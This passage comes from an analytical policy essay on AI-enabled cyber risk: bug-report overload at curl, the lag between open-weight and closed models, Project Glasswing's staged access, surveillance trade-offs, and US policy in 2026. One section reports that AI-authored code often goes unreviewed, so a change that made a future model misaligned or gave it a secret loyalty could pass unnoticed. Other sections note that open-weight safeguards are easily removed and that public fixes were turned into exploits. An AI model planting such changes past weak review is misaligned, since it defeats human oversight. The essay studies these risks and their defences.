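So far there is evidence of nuisance and sometimes real hardship, but not disaster. People have lost time, sleep, emails and money, but the courts are still hearing cases and curl is still releasing new versions. To become catastrophic, this kind of harm would have to reach an institution that people can't do without for even a few days, or weaken a defence against something worse.

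The first has not happened in any of these cases. The curl project could close for July because its users could wait. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt great relief and saw no sign of an attack, though he wrote in early August that it was too soon to be sure. A hospital emergency department or a disease-monitoring agency could not ask people to come back next month.

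There are signs of the second. Since 26 October 2026, curl has told people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them but attackers can also read them. Stenberg calls this part of a survival strategy and concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness. As in the earlier model of slow patching, attackers have more flaws to use when defenders fix fewer of the ones they know about, and overload tends to reduce how many they fix. Well-meaning people with good AI tools could therefore make a program less safe by reporting its flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

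On 15 September, six weeks after curl's team reopened to reports, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the project's most serious flaw for some time, which she had found with the company's scanner. A malicious server could in theory have used it to run its own code on somebody else's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had found it in July, a notice would have asked her to come back in August. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would have been extremely difficult, so this was not a near disaster, but someone could find a more serious flaw while the team is closed to reports.

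Overload could also weaken people's supervision of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. Somebody other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show traces, and below 30% for accounts that run fleets of agents. If one of those changes made a future model misaligned or gave it a secret loyalty, often no second person would have been in a position to notice.

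The eight-point gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very busy accounts probably cause most of it. The fleet accounts also had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so some of these developers were already skipping review before they had agents.

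## Can access be restricted, and at what cost?

Restricting access to AI could reduce both deliberate attacks and overload, but only while somebody can keep the dangerous ability from spreading. New abilities usually appear first in closed models and later in open-weight ones, after a delay called the capability lag. A company can protect the public by holding back its own model only during that lag, because afterward people can get much the same ability elsewhere.

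### How long is the lag?

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performs similarly. One test has 70 short tasks, ranging from some that suit a data analyst who knows little about security to eight that call for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

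In the other test, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, rather than because it can't break into the next computer. The results cover only hacking, and the real lag may be slightly shorter because the testers did not tune the open-weight models for best performance.

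Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measures ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when the best closed model was no better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counts a closed model as better only if the difference is statistically significant.

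The measured lag depends on whether an open-weight model that scores slightly lower than a closed one counts as having caught up. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from 1 January, 153 from 1 March and 156 from 1 May, and the best open-weight model scores 152 on 1 July. Strictly, the open-weight model has caught up only with January's model, which was the best until 1 March, so the lag is four months. If the gap between 152 and 153 could be noise, it has also caught up with March's model, which was the best until 1 May, so the lag is two months. Epoch's average lag rises from four months to six on the strict version.

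| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict version) |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2's attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch thinks it may have underestimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, and Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public test results.

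People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

### Can anyone make it longer?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so any restriction has to take effect before release. Researchers are trying to make safeguards that last, either by keeping harmful material out of the training data or by making models resistant to tampering. A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attack, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Leaving out data may work better for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at fixing code already has many of the skills needed to find flaws in it.

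Governments can also try to slow the developers who are catching up. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers were able to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against this until 16 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) concludes that attempts to hold back Chinese developers have not worked as hoped. The attempts may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how short the lag would be without them.

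Closed developers also want to stop distillation, in which someone trains a cheap model on an expensive model's answers. Restricting public access should make this harder, but developers that can improve a model through further training depend less on copying their rivals. Z.ai, for example, produced GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more practice on a wider range of tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

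### Project Glasswing

Even if a company can't confine a capability permanently, it can stage access by giving the capability to vetted users first and the public later. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

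Project Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found the project's first 10,000 flaws, all of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is more than 200 a day. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

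In July, AISI warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind did not predict how soon one would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability. By the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at writing exploits.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they fix the flaws they find. Suppose they find flaws at a steady rate until a comparable open-weight model comes out, and each flaw takes the same time to fix, including installing the patch. The table shows what share of the flaws they will have fixed by the model's release.

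| Time to patch and install | Two-week head start | 20-week head start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 95% |
| 30 days | None | 79% |
| 90 days | None | 36% |

Glasswing's head start was about 20 weeks, which is long enough to help a lot if patches take a month. But this calculation leaves out the overload that curl's maintainers described. Anthropic says progress is now limited by people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. If the queue grows, the average fix will take longer and a smaller share of flaws will be patched during the head start.

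A security fix can also help attackers before it reaches users. Mozilla publishes fixes to its Firefox browser before it ships them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers may therefore have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, whether or not access to AI models is restricted.

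### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was also a form of staged access, but it lasted only about two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and have set no date for ending this requirement.

Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn the makers of a few important programs, but too short for most fixes to reach users. Axios reports that Z.ai also admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

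A longer delay would have hurt Z.ai more than Anthropic, because Anthropic could charge its partners while it kept the model closed and still sell a version to the public later. A company that attracts users by giving its weights away loses some of that advantage every week it waits. The delay also protects fewer people if a rival is about to release something similar. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since the developer who waits least determines when the capability becomes widely available.

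### Defenders who don't get the tools

Even after its expansion, Glasswing included only about 200 organisations. A small water company outside it would benefit when Microsoft fixed Windows, but could not use Mythos Preview to check its own control software.

Vetted users can scan other people's code, as Luna Tong did when she used Anthropic's tool to find the serious flaw in curl. This works well for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. But a town with its own parking software would have to know that such help exists, ask for it and show its code to a stranger.

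Open-weight models also let defenders do more with the same money, though criminals benefit from the lower prices too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, it calculates an average cost per task of $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. A charity with $1,000 could pay for 80 such tasks with Claude or about 3,600 with DeepSeek.

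Staged access also leaves defenders dependent on the supplier's filters, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs the company, as saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

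Both may be right about different victims. Unlike Hugging Face, most hospitals would first need someone to build them a product. That is an argument for getting defensive tools to hospitals early rather than relying on a public release to provide them.

### The power to grant access

Whoever runs a staged release decides which companies learn first about weaknesses that affect everybody. They may also hold a long list of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a spy or a thief. The organisations Anthropic left out had no vote on its choice of partners and no obvious way to appeal, though it may have chosen well.

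A government can take over this power, as the US government did in June when it made Anthropic suspend two models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* lists protection against such orders as a benefit of open-weight models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for these models is that they prevent extreme concentrations of power.

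Restrictions can also drive people to less controlled models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* observes that such models become more attractive as American authorities and companies tighten their rules. A customer who moves from a monitored service to a private copy may have no harmful plans, but nobody will be able to tell if that changes.

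Governments could limit the gatekeeper's power by publishing the criteria for access, letting applicants appeal and giving the decision to more than one body. These measures would make favouritism harder, but they would also take time. With a lag of four to seven months, an applicant who waited three months for an answer would lose around half of the head start.

### What a vulnerable world might require

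Staged access assumes that the capability will eventually become public and that society will be able to cope by then. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom says that to survive any invention as dangerous as his hypothetical easy-to-make nuclear bomb, a civilisation would need to monitor everyone, everywhere, in real time. In some cases, the surveillance system would have to exist before the invention did.

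Even a very accurate monitoring system would flag many innocent people. In the earlier model of expected attacks, 100 of a billion AI users wanted to commit mass murder. Suppose the system catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would then flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each would-be attacker. Investigators would have to look into all of them, and whoever ran the system could add political opponents to the list without anyone noticing.

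The supplier of a closed model can do some monitoring on its own computers. For open-weight models, the monitor would have to watch data centres, rented servers and, eventually, people's homes. Someone who fears a surveillance state therefore has a reason to support early restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also says his paper does not settle whether mass surveillance or stronger global government would be desirable, because it leaves out other strong considerations. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept a large increase in it if that were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. A vulnerability can close again if a protective technology makes the damage bearable at a reasonable price.

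It is hard to know whether the surveillance is necessary. A government that waits for proof may get it only when a disaster happens. If it acts without proof, people lose privacy because of a danger that may not exist, and the officials who run the system will have a strong incentive to say the danger is real.

Bostrom also describes narrower measures that would give partial protection against particular threats. For biology, these include background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineers and limits on who may own certain instruments. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own synthesis machines. These measures would hamper a biological attacker whichever AI model they used for advice, and would affect far fewer people than monitoring every computer user.

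### Strengthening society while access spreads

Several writers would accept that AI will spread and put most of the effort into defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, where the d can stand for "defensive". In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders, and prefer ones that don't put a central authority in charge of everyone's safety. Examples include technologies for cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and more secure software.

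In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can see a capability coming and prepare for it. She doubts that governments can confine a capability permanently, because the computing power it requires keeps falling and they would have to control more and more people's hardware.

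In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few suppliers is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They recommend resilience instead, and would place most defences where attacks happen rather than inside the model. An email provider, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

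The Lawfare article on hacking is blunter, and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

Evidence from 2026 supports the argument that restrictions are hard to enforce, since a comparable open-weight model followed Mythos Preview within five months. It gives less support to the hope that society will adapt in time, because a delay of four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser but not to replace a hospital's old equipment or build a vaccine factory.

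Suppose a defence takes three years to build and the lag before access spreads is six months, so society is exposed for two and a half years. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year during that time, the total risk is about 2.5%. Doubling the lag to a year lowers this to about 2%, while building the defence in half the time lowers it to about 1%. In this example, building the defence faster reduces the risk more than keeping the technology secret for longer, although a government could try to do both.

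### When no defence is affordable

This reasoning fails if nobody can build the defence at a reasonable price. A longer lag would then only postpone the danger, and each of these writers would have to rely on something else.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin would first make people liable for harm. If that were not enough, he suggests that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large-scale computing hardware would be built to stop working without regular approval from several international bodies. The pause would give people time to prepare, but it would not erase models they had already downloaded.

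Toner's approach depends on there being useful ways to prepare during the buffer. If no preparation would help, her reasoning would favour keeping the capability closed for as long as possible and accepting the increasingly intrusive controls she hopes to avoid. By then, governments would at least know more about the threat than they do now.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably look for an obstacle outside the AI, such as a material that attackers need and suppliers can control. They would also want good evidence that the threat was real, because they are wary of drastic measures against speculative dangers. This approach could fail against the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines, because its materials are in every home and the evidence would come only after a city had been destroyed.

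People who expect such a threat therefore have a strong reason to stop the capability from appearing, as MIRI wants to do with superintelligence. People who think the threat very unlikely can reasonably refuse to accept the sacrifices that would require. For most of the dangers in between, including hacking and many biological threats, defences exist but are late, incomplete or underfunded.

### The dispute over open-weight models

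Nearly 150 companies, including Google, xAI and OpenAI, signed the July letter against new restrictions on open-weight models, Hindustan Times reports. The signatories also defended distillation as ordinary practice, not theft, though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms by distilling its models. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Meta has used free models to undercut closed rivals, and Nvidia sells more chips in more places if many small companies build AI.

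Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban and has described open models as a public good, but he doesn't want developers to release highly capable models without conditions. He supports mandatory safety tests, controls on chips and action against distillation. According to Kumari, after Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, it called on governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors.

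Hindustan Times objects that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. This is a fair objection to chip controls, which make it harder for newcomers to catch up, but a weaker one to safety tests. Testing costs small developers relatively more, but few of them will have to do it if the rule covers only the most capable models.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and by then anyone who wanted a copy could have had one. The US government can't make a company in Beijing submit a model before releasing it. It could forbid American hosting firms to offer untested models, which would stop most businesses from using them but do little to stop a criminal who rents servers abroad.

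### The American position in December 2026

The US government has not settled on one policy. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. The White House also introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open ones. Open models therefore get less scrutiny than closed ones, even though suppliers can switch off only the closed ones.

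Members of Congress have proposed both tighter control and wider release of AI models. A House bill introduced in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order would work much better on a closed model than on an open-weight one.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress advanced on 1 September, would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the bill as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress.

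In November, House Republicans on the homeland security committee and the select committee on China publicised a report that goes further, proposing a national programme to build American open-weight models. The programme would include public computing power, shared testing facilities and purchases by federal agencies. The report also suggests giving developers a lawful way to train on the output of leading closed models, a proposal Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight.

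The report shows that banning Chinese models would be expensive. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models, and in August 60% of its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Uren thinks the report is vague about the security risks to such companies and that the larger danger is the United States coming to depend on China.

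Much of the argument in Washington is therefore about whose open-weight models people should use. A good American model would make the United States less dependent on China, but it would be just as hard to recall and could help criminals just as much.

The November elections gave the Democrats control of both houses from January, and bills that don't become law before then will lapse. Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting one broad AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits of AI that helps build better AI and more reporting of safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

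Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a way to combine wide access with testing. American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The paper proposes granting it on condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent evaluation.

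The think tank admits that the range of models suitable for such releases is narrow, because a model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The evaluators would also have to avoid comparing each model only with the previous one, and be willing to refuse a release even when a foreign model is nearly as dangerous.
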